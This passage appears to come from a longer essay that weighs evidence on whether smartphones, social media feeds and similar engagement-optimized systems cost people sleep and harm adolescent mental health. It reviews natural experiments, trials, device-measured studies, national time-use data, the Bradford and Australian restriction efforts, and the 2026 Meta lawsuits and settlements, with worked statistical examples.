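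Sleep is the clearest test of premise (3), which holds that AI systems take time partly from things people value more. Nobody can sleep for someone else, and the score a feed uses to rank posts doesn't include sleep. Researchers can also measure sleep fairly well with a wrist device, which they can't do for friendship or deliberation.

The length of a night's sleep depends on four quantities:

time asleep = (time of getting up − time of going to bed) − time taken to fall asleep − time awake in the night

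A phone could change the last three of these in four ways. It could delay bedtime. Exciting or upsetting content could leave a person too alert to fall asleep, and light from the screen could hold back melatonin, the hormone that helps set the body's daily rhythm. Messages could also wake the person during the night. If the woman with the phone goes to bed at 10:40 instead of 10:00 and her alarm still rings at 6:30, she loses forty minutes of sleep, but she loses none if she can get up at 7:10. Later bedtimes should therefore reduce sleep most on working days and among people who have to get up at a fixed hour.

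### Broadband in Germany

The best causal evidence comes from the spread of fast internet. *Broadband Internet, Digital Temptations, and Sleep* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2017) used a German survey that asked 24,680 adults under 60 about their sleep and internet connection between 2008 and 2012. Because people who buy broadband may differ from those who don't, the study relied on differences in the telephone network that affected access to broadband. Broadband over telephone lines cost much more for homes over 4,200 metres from the nearest distribution point, and engineers had placed these points long before anyone wanted fast internet. Parts of East Germany had also installed optical lines in the early 1990s that proved incompatible with this type of broadband.

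With a single such accident, the calculation would be

effect of broadband = (difference in sleep between near and distant homes) ÷ (difference in the share with broadband)

Living beyond the threshold distance lowered the chance of having broadband by about 14 percentage points. If people living within the threshold slept 3.5 minutes less than those beyond it, the estimated effect of having broadband would be 3.5 ÷ 0.14, or 25 minutes less sleep.

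Using their full model, Billari and colleagues found that broadband reduced sleep on working days by 25 minutes. They also found that it made people 25 percentage points more likely to sleep six hours or less. For adults aged 30 and under, the estimated loss was 70 minutes. There was no significant effect at weekends, which is consistent with people going to bed later but still waking to a fixed alarm on working days. The journal version, *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep* (2018), attributes the results to people with work or family constraints on their time.

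The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range from almost zero to about 50 minutes. Dividing by 0.14 also magnifies errors. If people in remote homes slept three minutes longer for some other reason, that would look like a broadband effect of more than twenty minutes. The results held when Billari and colleagues allowed for differences between regions and left out people who had moved. But respondents reported their sleep from memory, in whole hours. The estimate also applies only to people in households whose choice depended on the extra cost, and they may not be typical.

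The size of the sleep loss is also hard to believe given how many people changed their habits. Broadband raised the share of people using a computer at home every day by 27 percentage points. If these new daily users accounted for the whole loss, each would have lost about an hour and a half of sleep a night. People who already used a computer every day may also have stayed up later, in which case the loss per person would be smaller.

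Billari and colleagues also analysed 10,869 German time diaries from 2012 and 2013. For every ten minutes of screen use between nine and midnight on a weekday, people's sleep differed by this many minutes:

| | Ages 18–59 | Ages 18–30 | Ages 31–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer games | −2.5 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
| Computers and smartphones | −1.7 | +1.1 | −3.4 |
| Television | −0.8 | +2.2 | −1.6 |

The figures for games and for computers and smartphones in the youngest group are not statistically significant. The rest suggest that most evening screen time replaces other evening activities, and perhaps a tenth to a third replaces sleep. The hour of use matters more than the device. People watching television at 11 p.m. slept about 32 minutes less than those who were not, and people on a computer or phone at that hour slept about 30 minutes less.

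In the diaries, young adults who used computers and phones in the evening slept no less than others their age, which doesn't support the 70-minute loss. The two results are hard to reconcile because the diaries lacked precise addresses, so Billari and colleagues could not use the network accident with them. The diaries are consistent with the survey about mornings, since the associations shrank or disappeared at weekends and among people without early obligations.

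This evidence covers the internet of 2008 to 2013, before short-video feeds. It compares fast internet with slow or none, and people with fast internet may also have stayed up to read the news or write to a friend. It is also unclear whether they regretted trading sleep for time online. Their satisfaction with sleep fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but across all ages the change was not statistically significant.

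### A trial with sleep watches

A trial that restricts social media is more relevant to the argument about feeds. Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025), in *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, recruited 67 students in Flanders who reported using social media for at least two hours a day. All wore watches that recorded their movement, which software used to estimate sleep. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly chose 35 students and, for two weeks, set their phones to close social media apps after 30 minutes a day.

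The limit cut social media use in the restricted group from 84 minutes a day to 20, and total phone use from 198 minutes to 129. But these students slept about four minutes less a night than before, while the others slept about two minutes more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Maerevoet and colleagues calculated that their data were about six times more likely if the limit did not lengthen sleep than if it did. They also cite a review that found two earlier trials of reduced screen time and sleep, neither of which had a significant effect.

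A small trial can miss a small gain, and the students' average sleep varied by about half an hour from person to person. The limit applied to the whole day and did not target video services. A student could have complied by giving up forty minutes of scrolling on the bus while still scrolling for half an hour in bed. Because the researchers excluded people who had symptoms of depression or took sleeping medication, the result may not apply to the people who sleep worst. Even so, if an hour of feeds usually reduced sleep by twenty minutes, a trial like this would have had a good chance of showing it.

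The trial's results may differ from the German study's because students can often get up later. Broadband also gave people something new to do late in the evening, whereas students who had a limit on Instagram could still watch a series.

### What phones and watches record

Many older studies asked people to recall both their phone use and their sleep, and people recall phone use badly. For *Associations Between Both Smartphone Addiction and Objectively Measured Smartphone Use and Sleep*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of a week's phone use from 17,713 students at one Chinese university. Compared with students who used their phones for up to three hours a day, those who used them for three to six hours reported 5.5 minutes more sleep a night, and those who used them for nine hours or more reported 6.7 minutes less.

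These differences are tiny compared with the large gap in phone use. The students' scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire were associated with a larger difference of 15.5 minutes. Losing control of one's phone use may be worse for sleep than using the phone a lot. But the students also reported their own sleep, and those who feel bad about their habits may answer both sets of questions more negatively.

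The association is harder to find when a device measures sleep. In *Beyond self-report*, Breare, McAlpine and colleagues (2026) followed 62 students at Curtin University in Australia for two weeks, using phone records and wrist accelerometers. The students averaged about two hours of social media a day. Those who used it more did not sleep less, go to sleep later or take longer to fall asleep, and nobody slept measurably worse after a day of heavier use.

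When Breare and colleagues examined apps separately, they found that students who averaged an extra hour of TikTok a day went to sleep 26 minutes later and that heavier Snapchat users fell asleep faster. The TikTok result is plausible, but the researchers ran 32 tests, covering four apps, four measures of sleep and two kinds of comparison, and one or two should come out significant by chance. Heavier TikTok users also did not sleep less overall, so they may have made up the time in the morning. The researchers had only daily totals, so they could not tell an hour of TikTok at lunch from an hour at midnight.

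*Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) summarizes a study by Nagata and colleagues in which an app logged when 657 American teenagers, aged 15 on average, used their Android phones. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, they used their phones for an average of 50.1 minutes, including 32.7 minutes on social media, a category that included YouTube. Just over half used their phones between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once during the study, for an average of 23.7 minutes.

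The study did not measure sleep. Many 15-year-olds are still awake at half past ten anyway, so part of the 50 minutes would not have been spent asleep. But school leaves them little chance to sleep in, and Nagata and colleagues cite evidence that as little as 10 to 15 minutes of extra sleep is associated with better cognitive and mental health outcomes. If even a quarter of the 50 minutes replaced sleep, the loss would be in that range.

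*Sleep and smartphone use* (Decorte, Poels and colleagues, 2026) found that people slept slightly more on days when they used their phones in bed more than usual. In the study, 68 Belgian adults donated two weeks of records from their iPhones and Apple Watches. They averaged 32 minutes a day on their phones in bed and slept 7.3 hours. The paper reports an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Based on the overall spread in the data, this is roughly 7 minutes more sleep for 44 more minutes on the phone in bed.

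These results do not establish that phones in bed help people sleep. Someone who stays in bed on a free Sunday has more time both to sleep and to scroll. The model included only sleep and phone use, so it did not adjust for free time. The watch may also have recorded quiet scrolling as sleep. In Apple's tests, it correctly identified only 75% of waking time. If it recorded a quarter of the extra 44 minutes as sleep, it would have overstated sleep by 11 minutes, which is more than the whole effect. Decorte and colleagues also caution that longer sleep could mean poorer rest.

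### Sleeplessness as a cause of phone use

Suppose a woman wakes at two worrying about a deadline and can't get back to sleep. After twenty minutes she picks up her phone and watches clips until three. Her records show forty minutes of use at night and an hour of lost sleep, but the worry woke her. She picked up the phone because it is quiet, needs no lamp and takes her mind off the deadline. Some people deliberately use media as a sleep aid, and Breare and colleagues cite research on people who open TikTok because they are bored in bed.

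When sleeplessness leads to phone use, studies that only compare users will exaggerate the harm phones do to sleep, and Wallsten's American figures have the same problem. Other influences hide harm. For example, someone with two jobs may have time for neither sleep nor scrolling, which makes light phone use look bad for sleep.

Studies that follow people over time can partly separate the two directions. Maerevoet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which social media use had a modest but significant correlation of −0.12 with later sleep health across five studies. The correlation between poor sleep and later social media use was −0.05 and not significant, but only two studies had tested it. Both directions could operate on the same night if worry first keeps her awake and the clips then keep her up after the worry has faded.

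### Which routes have support

Later bedtimes are the best-supported route to lost sleep. The German results fit this, with losses on working days and none at weekends. Sullivan, Dubicka and colleagues (2026), in *The longitudinal effects of social media on sleep among youth*, reviewed 12 studies that followed young people for between a few months and six years. About 70% of them linked social media use to later bedtimes or to taking longer to fall asleep. However, the studies relied heavily on self-reports. In an Australian one, frequent users reported shorter sleep, but their parents noticed no difference. A six-year Finnish study of teenagers found that active social media use did not predict their bedtimes.

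The evidence for arousal is weaker. Yin and colleagues describe a study of 44,000 Reddit users in which people who posted at least four times in the hour before bedtime had about four times the risk of falling asleep late, compared with people who had posted two to five hours before. But posting may have delayed their sleep by keeping them up later rather than by arousing them. The Ghent students took only about eight minutes to fall asleep before the trial began, so the limit could hardly have shortened that time.

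Evening light is known to suppress melatonin, but how much sleep people lose as a result is less clear. In an experiment that Yin and colleagues cite, light no brighter than a phone screen halved melatonin levels, though this may shorten sleep only slightly. The effect has little to do with optimization, because an e-book and a feed on the same screen give off the same light. A better-tuned feed increases exposure only if it keeps the person looking for longer.

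Billari and colleagues cite an American poll in which 20% of people aged 19 to 29 said that calls, texts or emails woke them at least a few times a week. How much sleep they lost is unclear, since a person may glance at a message and fall asleep again within a minute. The overnight use that Nagata and colleagues recorded could come from teenagers whom a message woke or who had not yet gone to sleep. The Ghent trial hardly tested whether messages disrupt sleep, because the researchers deliberately left messaging apps unrestricted.

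These findings may not carry over to chatbots. Like a feed, a late-night conversation with a chatbot has no set end, since each reply can prompt another question. But a good reply might settle the worry that was keeping someone awake.

### Why Americans report more sleep

If screens were steadily eating into sleep, national averages should show it, and the American ones show the opposite. According to USAFacts' *Are Americans sleeping more or less?* (2026), the average time that people aged 15 and over spent sleeping or trying to sleep rose by 28 minutes a day between 2003 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 2025 average at 9.03 hours. A comparison with the 2013 figures, from Sleep Review's *American Time Use Survey Average Sleep Times* (2014), shows that the increase was widespread:

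| | 2013 (hours) | 2025 (hours) | Change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 8.74 | 9.03 | +17 |
| Weekdays | 8.48 | 8.76 | +17 |
| Weekends and holidays | 9.34 | 9.68 | +20 |
| Men | 8.65 | 8.93 | +17 |
| Women | 8.82 | 9.13 | +19 |

The weekday figures are the most awkward for the argument, because working days are when a later bedtime should cost most.

The nine-hour figure includes naps and spells of sleeplessness, so it is closer to time set aside for sleep than to actual sleep. Using diaries also raises the figure. In Germany, diaries gave a weekday average of 7.8 hours for adults under 60, while adults of the same ages who were asked how long they usually slept gave an average of 6.8.

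A constant exaggeration would not affect the trend, but this one may have grown since 2003, when hardly anyone had a smartphone in bed. If a respondent now goes to bed at eleven, scrolls until half past and tells the interviewer that she went to sleep at eleven, the diary overstates her sleep by half an hour. The Belgian adults spent 32 minutes on their phones in bed, so an error of this kind could be as large as the whole rise. It would be that large only if nearly everyone behaved like them and reported all of that time as sleep, so the error probably explains only part of the increase.

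Differences in sleep by age don't clearly point to harm from phones either. *Pew study examines how Americans spend time* (2026), a local news report on an analysis of the same survey, states that adults in their twenties sleep the most, at 9 hours 18 minutes for men and 9 hours 32 minutes for women. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 spend 10.9 hours a day on sleep and other personal care, more than any older group, although they also spend the most time on games and leisure computer use. But young people may need more sleep, and many have no job or small children to get up for. Comparing age groups can't show how long young people would sleep without their phones, which is what we would need to know to measure the effect of phones.

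The rise refutes the claim that screens have cut the average American's recorded sleep since 2003. It also makes the German estimate hard to apply to whole populations. A loss of 25 minutes on five days a week averages 18 minutes a day. If every American had gained broadband after 2003 and lost that much sleep, something else would have had to add 46 minutes for the total to rise by 28. Working from home, which removes the morning commute, and an ageing population could explain some of such a large increase, but perhaps not all of it.

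These figures don't rule out a smaller loss, or one confined to some groups. If one person in ten had lost half an hour of sleep and everyone else had gained 34 minutes, the average would still have risen by about 28 minutes. The people most likely to have lost sleep are those who use screens late and have to get up early, such as teenagers on school nights and parents with jobs. The national average combines them with retired people and everyone else who can sleep in.

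## Adolescent mental health

Lost sleep is one way social media could harm teenagers. A broader claim is that smartphones and social media have made many of them depressed and anxious. Researchers disagree about this claim more sharply than about any other part of premise (3).

### The two positions

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage distress since about 2012. Around that time, most American teenagers were getting phones with a camera and constant internet access. On this view, much of their social life moved from meeting friends to posting and scrolling, and they slept less, spent less time with other people and found it harder to concentrate. Haidt also stresses that whole age groups changed at once, so a girl who quits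 Instagram on her own still has classmates whose friendships take place partly there.

Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, all psychologists who study young people or digital media, hold that the average effects of phones and social media on adolescent mental health are small, mixed or unproven. They don't rule out harm to some teenagers. Odgers has warned that blaming phones may distract from other causes of distress, and Orben has studied whether young people are more sensitive to social media at certain ages.

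Official reviews are closer to the second group on the state of the evidence. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the US Surgeon General's office that found too little evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children. Several governments have nevertheless restricted it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. People who think a product should be shown to be safe before children use it can support a restriction on evidence that others find too weak to justify cutting teenagers off from their friends.

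### Trends across countries

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, rose in the 2010s, and several other English-speaking countries recorded similar rises. Haidt and Twenge regard the timing as important evidence, because a cause confined to one country, such as an American school policy, could not explain a rise in several. Critics reply that the pattern is less uniform in other countries where teenagers also have phones. They add that doctors who screen more patients for depression will record more cases even if nothing else changes.

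Trends can rule out causes that came at the wrong time or in the wrong places. They can't separate the effect of phones from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years, and each country has only one history to compare. Unlike most experiments, though, they would include any harm that affects a whole generation together.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Studies that compare teenagers with each other often find a correlation of around 0.1 between time on social media and symptoms of depression or anxiety. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the prediction is

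predicted distress = 0.1 × use

Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of two hours, and scores on a distress questionnaire have a standard deviation of ten points. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.1 gives:

| Use compared with the average | Predicted score compared with the average | Chance of being in the most distressed tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours less | −1 point | 8% |
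| Average | 0 | 10% |
| Two hours more | +1 point | 12% |
| Four hours more | +2 points | 14% |

Use accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation), so knowing how long a girl spends on Instagram is almost no help in predicting how she feels. But heavy users (third row of the table) would be 1.5 times as likely as light users (first row) to be in the most distressed tenth. If heavier use caused that difference, it would matter in a country with millions of teenagers.

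A correlation of this size doesn't easily explain a large national rise. If average use rose by two hours a day and the whole correlation were causal, the share of teenagers above the old cut-off for the most distressed tenth would rise from 10% to about 12%. For that share to reach 15%, the average distress score would have to rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation, two and a half times the increase in this example.

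Haidt and Twenge therefore need the true effect to be larger than the correlation suggests, and it could be. People recall their phone use badly, and random errors in recall weaken a correlation. If reported use has a correlation of only 0.5 with actual use, a true correlation of 0.2 shows up as 0.1. But unhappy teenagers may overstate how much they scroll, which would strengthen the correlation. Girls may also scroll because they are already depressed or lonely, in which case the correlation would exaggerate the effect of scrolling even if researchers measured phone use perfectly.

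### Following the same children for years

Long-term cohort studies question the same children repeatedly, which lets researchers compare each child with herself. A simple version of the calculation is

distress next year = personal level + *b* × (use this year − usual use) + other influences

The personal level accounts for whatever stays the same about a child, such as a difficult home or an anxious temperament. The coefficient *b* shows whether she tends to feel worse after a year of using social media more than she usually does. Researchers can also swap the two variables to see whether she tends to use social media more after a year of feeling worse than usual.

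Jason Nagata and his colleagues studied a large American cohort that children joined at the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, the child tended to report more depressive symptoms a year later. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This supports the view that social media contributes to distress, and counts against the view that the correlation only reflects unhappy children turning to their phones.

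A cohort study is still weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. If a child changes school, loses her friends and spends her evenings online, both her use and her later distress may come from the move. Cohort studies that survey children a year apart can also miss short-lived effects in either direction, because moods change within weeks.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A natural experiment comes closer to testing cause. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages over the next two years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges where access had not changed. They found that mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and their evidence suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were one reason.

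Because a whole campus gained access to Facebook at about the same time, the estimate includes harm to students who hardly used it but lived among people who did, which most experiments miss. The main assumption is that nothing else happened at each college just as the site opened there.

The study is less clear evidence about today's teenagers, because its participants were college students with desktop computers. It also fits the argument about optimization poorly, because the Facebook that first reached these campuses did not yet have a news feed or rank posts by predicted engagement. If Facebook made students unhappy, it did so without the kind of system that premise (2) describes.

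### The 2025 deactivation study

In 2025 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and many colleagues published an experiment on Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American presidential election. They paid randomly chosen users to deactivate one of the two platforms until after the vote, while a control group stayed off for a much shorter time. Users who deactivated either platform for the longer period reported slightly better emotional states on average, measured by questions about happiness, depression and anxiety.

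The sample was far larger than in earlier experiments, so the study could detect effects that a small trial would miss. The result is strong evidence that these platforms affected, on average, how their adult users felt during the campaign. But the improvement was small, and staying offline may help more than usual in the weeks before a bitter election. The study included only adults, so it can't settle how the platforms affect 13-year-olds.

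### Averages over restriction trials

Smaller trials ask people to give up or limit social media for between a day and several weeks. Ferguson combined such trials in a 2024 meta-analysis and concluded that their weighted average effect on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch reanalysed the same trials and objected that Ferguson had mixed very short trials with longer ones. They argued that heavy users who stop for a day or two may feel worse because of something like withdrawal, and that only trials lasting weeks can show a benefit.

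Averaging short and long trials of giving up social media can hide opposite effects. Suppose five short trials find that people feel worse by 0.1 standard deviations, and five longer trials of the same size find that they feel better by 0.2. The overall average is an improvement of only 0.05, so a reader might conclude that giving up social media does almost nothing, even though neither set of trials found an effect close to that average.

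Splitting the trials by length carries its own risk, because an analyst who chooses the cutoff after seeing the results can often find one that gives the desired answer. Long trials also tend to lose the participants who find them hardest, and all participants know whether they have given up their apps, which may affect how they describe their mood. The best response is probably longer trials with the analysis fixed in advance.

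Even a longer trial can show the effects of reducing social media use only if participants reduce it. The four experiments by Bradley and colleagues had more than 870 participants, but the vast majority of those asked to cut back exceeded their limits (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). The lack of improvement in mental health is good evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did.

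### Hours and compulsive use

Most of these studies measure hours, but two girls who each spend three hours a day on social media may use it very differently. One might chat to her cousins and stop when dinner is ready. The other might repeatedly fail to cut down, argue with her family about her use and feel distressed when she can't open the apps. Questionnaires on problematic use include items on all three of these problems.

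Besides its results on time, Nagata's group has linked higher problematic-use scores to more depressive symptoms and worse sleep among young adolescents. The survey of Chinese students found a similar contrast for sleep.

This distinction explains some of the disagreement. If compulsive use causes the harm and only a minority of users are compulsive, a study that measures hours will group them with many people who just like their phones, and it will find a weak correlation. However, part of the stronger link with problematic use may come from the questions used to measure it. A girl who says that she uses Instagram to escape bad moods, a common item on these scales, has already reported bad moods. Depression may also weaken self-control generally, which would make compulsive use a symptom of it. The scales are therefore better at identifying who may need help than at showing what caused their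 problems.

### How a small average can hide large harm

Suppose social media worsens the mental health of 5% of teenagers by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is a loss of 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. If half of all teenagers also gain 0.1 standard deviations because they keep in touch with friends, the average effect is zero, even though fifty pupils in a school of a thousand would still be seriously worse off.

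A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.05. To find the fifty pupils, researchers would have to know beforehand how to recognize them, perhaps by earlier symptoms or a high score for problematic use. If they instead test girls, boys, younger children, heavy users and other groups afterwards, they will probably find some group that appears to suffer only by chance.

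This reasoning shows that large harm to a few users is compatible with a small average effect, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists. Someone could use the same arithmetic to defend almost any claim about a hidden minority. The small averages do rule out severe harm to most users, unless the harm acts on the whole group rather than on individual users.

### Harm that works through a whole peer group

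An ordinary trial randomizes individuals. It can measure what happens to a girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay, and it can't measure what would happen if they all left. A simple model separates the two. Let *u* be her daily hours on social media and *ū* the average among her classmates, who use it at least as much as she does. Her distress is

D = 0.2*u* + 0.6*ū* + 0.3(*ū* − *u*)

The first term is the effect of her own use. The second is the effect of her classmates' use on her, even when she is offline, for example if they no longer want to meet after school. The third is the harm from missing what the others are talking about. The weights on all three terms are invented.

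If she alone cuts her use by two hours, the first term falls by 0.4 but the third rises by 0.6, so her distress increases by 0.2. In a trial, social media would appear to be good for her. If the whole class cuts down by two hours, nobody misses out on what the others are doing online, and distress falls by 1.6. But the second weight could also be negative, because classmates' use may help her when they answer her messages or tell her about a party. A class-wide restriction might then do more harm than an individual one. Trials that restrict only one person's use can't measure the size or the sign of that weight.

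Interviews from a British pilot suggest that missing out is a real drawback of restricting social media. Savanta, a market research company, worked with teenagers aged 13 to 17 on behalf of the British government for its *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). According to LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested*, families tried one of three restrictions for most of May: no social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., no social media apps at all, or 15 minutes a day for each app. Many teenagers reported better sleep and concentration and more time with family, but many also felt cut off from friends, especially from Snapchat group chats. Friends then adapted by texting, calling and meeting instead. Some parents compared the first days to withdrawal, which fits Haidt and Rausch's objection to short trials.

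The researchers thought restrictions were more likely to last when teenagers saw them as a shared norm. Compliance was worst with the 15-minute limit, and some participants moved to other platforms or devices. These accounts come from families who had agreed to take part and received a bonus for complying, and the pilot had no unrestricted comparison group. They can suggest how a group effect might work, but not how large it is.

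### The Bradford trial

A trial in Bradford, in northern England, is designed to measure effects on whole groups. Orben runs it with Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford study. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes it as the largest study yet of social media use and adolescent mental health. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers randomize entire school year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15. In half of the year groups, an app limits participants to one hour of social media a day and blocks it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. In the other half, the app only records use. After six weeks the researchers compare the groups, with self-reported anxiety as the main outcome.

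They hope to recruit about 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups. Because pupils in the same year influence one another, these count for less than 4,500 independent people. The usual formula is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of pupils, m the number in each year group and ρ the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between year groups. With about 136 pupils in each group and a ρ of 0.01, which is a guess, the trial has the precision of about 1,900 independent pupils. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. That is enough to find a moderate effect on a group, though an average effect as small as 0.05 would probably escape it.

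Arab48's *تجربة بريطانية تختبر أثر تقليل التواصل الاجتماعي في قلق المراهقين* (2026) reported in October that 4,000 pupils had joined a British trial testing whether using social media less affects adolescent anxiety, and that it had no results yet. The trial's registration gives May 2027 as the completion date. Pupils who don't take part can keep using social media as usual, so the restriction may cover less than a full year group, and friendships often cross year groups. The six-week restriction may also be too short for a class to build new habits of meeting. The British government plans to ban certain social media for under-16s by spring 2027, which could restrict the comparison groups too if the last of them start late.

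### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. If the rule worked, nearly everyone in a school class would use the platforms less at the same time. Barnes and colleagues surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before it took effect, and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Among the younger users, 15% to 19% reported using a fake account, while hardly any used software to disguise their location.

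The researchers estimated the law's effect with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. Someone aged 15 years and 11 months should resemble someone aged 16 years and one month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. The estimated difference in the chance of daily social media use was about five percentage points. But the calculation included only 49 adolescents below the cut-off and 38 above it. The 95% range runs from roughly −92 to +83 points, so the estimate is compatible with almost any effect, including a very large one.

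The simpler figures hint at a modest reduction:

| Age at follow-up | Used social media every day, before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% |

Daily use fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by nine in the older group, which the law didn't cover. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the law reduced daily use by about 18 points. That is a big assumption, since the older group had only 100 members and its rise may be partly chance. In every age group, more participants said they were spending extra time outdoors than said they were spending less. Many also reported using messaging apps more.

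Comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over has a further weakness if harm works through friends. The two groups are often in the same class, so a rule that changed the social life of the class would affect both, and comparing them would not reveal that effect.

So far, the results mainly concern enforcement. They don't test whether the rule improves mental health, because the study measured use and most under-16s had kept their access. Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026. They note that access to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% when Britain required age checks, so such rules can have more effect than this one did in its first months.

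School phone bans also apply to whole groups, and schools can enforce them more easily. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared English secondary schools with strict and permissive phone rules and found no difference in pupils' mental wellbeing or total phone use. The schools had chosen their own rules, so they may have differed in other ways. But the finding about total use suggests that pupils catch up after school, which would explain the similar wellbeing. A ban could still help pupils concentrate in lessons or talk to each other at lunch, even if it doesn't make them less anxious overall.

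### The verdicts of March 2026 and what followed

Courts have had to decide cases before better studies are available. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ruled for Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and made her ill. The jurors found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn users and caused her substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). They awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, and Meta has to pay 70% (KIOS, 2026, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

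A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He compared their effects to factory pollution that spreads to families, schools and hospitals, a legal version of the claim that harm reaches beyond individual users.

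Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports that Biedscheid also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, for under-18s in the state. He declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because such changes could infringe the company's right to free speech. The ruling leaves in place the features that matter most to the argument about optimization. Meta said it would appeal.

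Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every American state in the second week of a federal trial. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube paying and adopting similar limits. Under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., though direct messages are exempt from both. They can also choose a feed without personalized recommendations. Meta denied the states' allegations, as reported in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), and no jury ruled on them.

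The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of two teenage plaintiffs on 30 October. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Thousands of other lawsuits remain. A separate $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico came from a data privacy case and is unrelated to teenagers' health.

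### Why a liability finding does not settle the science

The Los Angeles jury decided a claim about one person. Jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence each side's lawyers chose to present. The jury could not observe Kaley growing up without Instagram. Even if the jurors were right about her, she could be one of the 5% in the earlier example, where the average effect across the population is zero. A verdict for Meta would not have shown that the platforms were safe for everyone else either.

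Liability also depended on questions that mental health studies don't address. The Los Angeles jury considered what the companies knew and whether they warned anyone, and the New Mexico jury considered whether Meta misled the public. A company can mislead people about a risk even if nobody knows how large the risk is. Settlements are even weaker evidence about causes, since a company may settle to avoid a larger penalty or to keep its executives from having to testify.

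The companies' main reply doesn't settle the science either. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teen mental health is complex and "cannot be linked to a single app", but most illnesses have several causes, and a product can be one of them. The trials revealed evidence that outside researchers rarely see, including a former employee's testimony about Meta's internal research. If the courts release the underlying data, it may help resolve the dispute more than the verdicts have.

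### How much of premise (3) depends on this dispute

If Haidt and Twenge are right, the evidence from teenagers very strongly supports premise (3), because they would be giving up their mental health along with their time. That omitted value would be large, and people could not easily protect it by leaving on their own.

If the sceptics are right, premise (3) loses its most alarming example but still has other evidence behind it. Adults who used the limit tool in the "Digital Addiction" experiment still reduced their use, and people who gave up Facebook or mobile internet still saw more of their friends and family. A girl who scrolls until dinner when she would rather have phoned her cousin supports the premise even if her depression score never changes.

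In either case, it would still be necessary to show that the findings about social media apply to AI. The evidence of harm at American colleges comes from a site without a ranked feed, and the 2025 deactivation study, like the earlier ones, did not isolate the effect of ranking. Under its settlement, Meta will offer teenagers in most of the country a feed without personalized recommendations, but those who choose it will differ from those who don't, so a fair comparison would still require assigning the feeds at random.

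## Whether competition protects users

Suppose the woman with the phone decides that her video app wastes her evenings. If a rival offers clips she likes as much and makes it easier to stop at ten, she can switch, and the first company loses the advertising revenue it earned from her. According to premise (4), such pressure doesn't reliably correct the problem. Whether it does depends largely on what companies have to do to win users' time from each other.

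### The price of a free app

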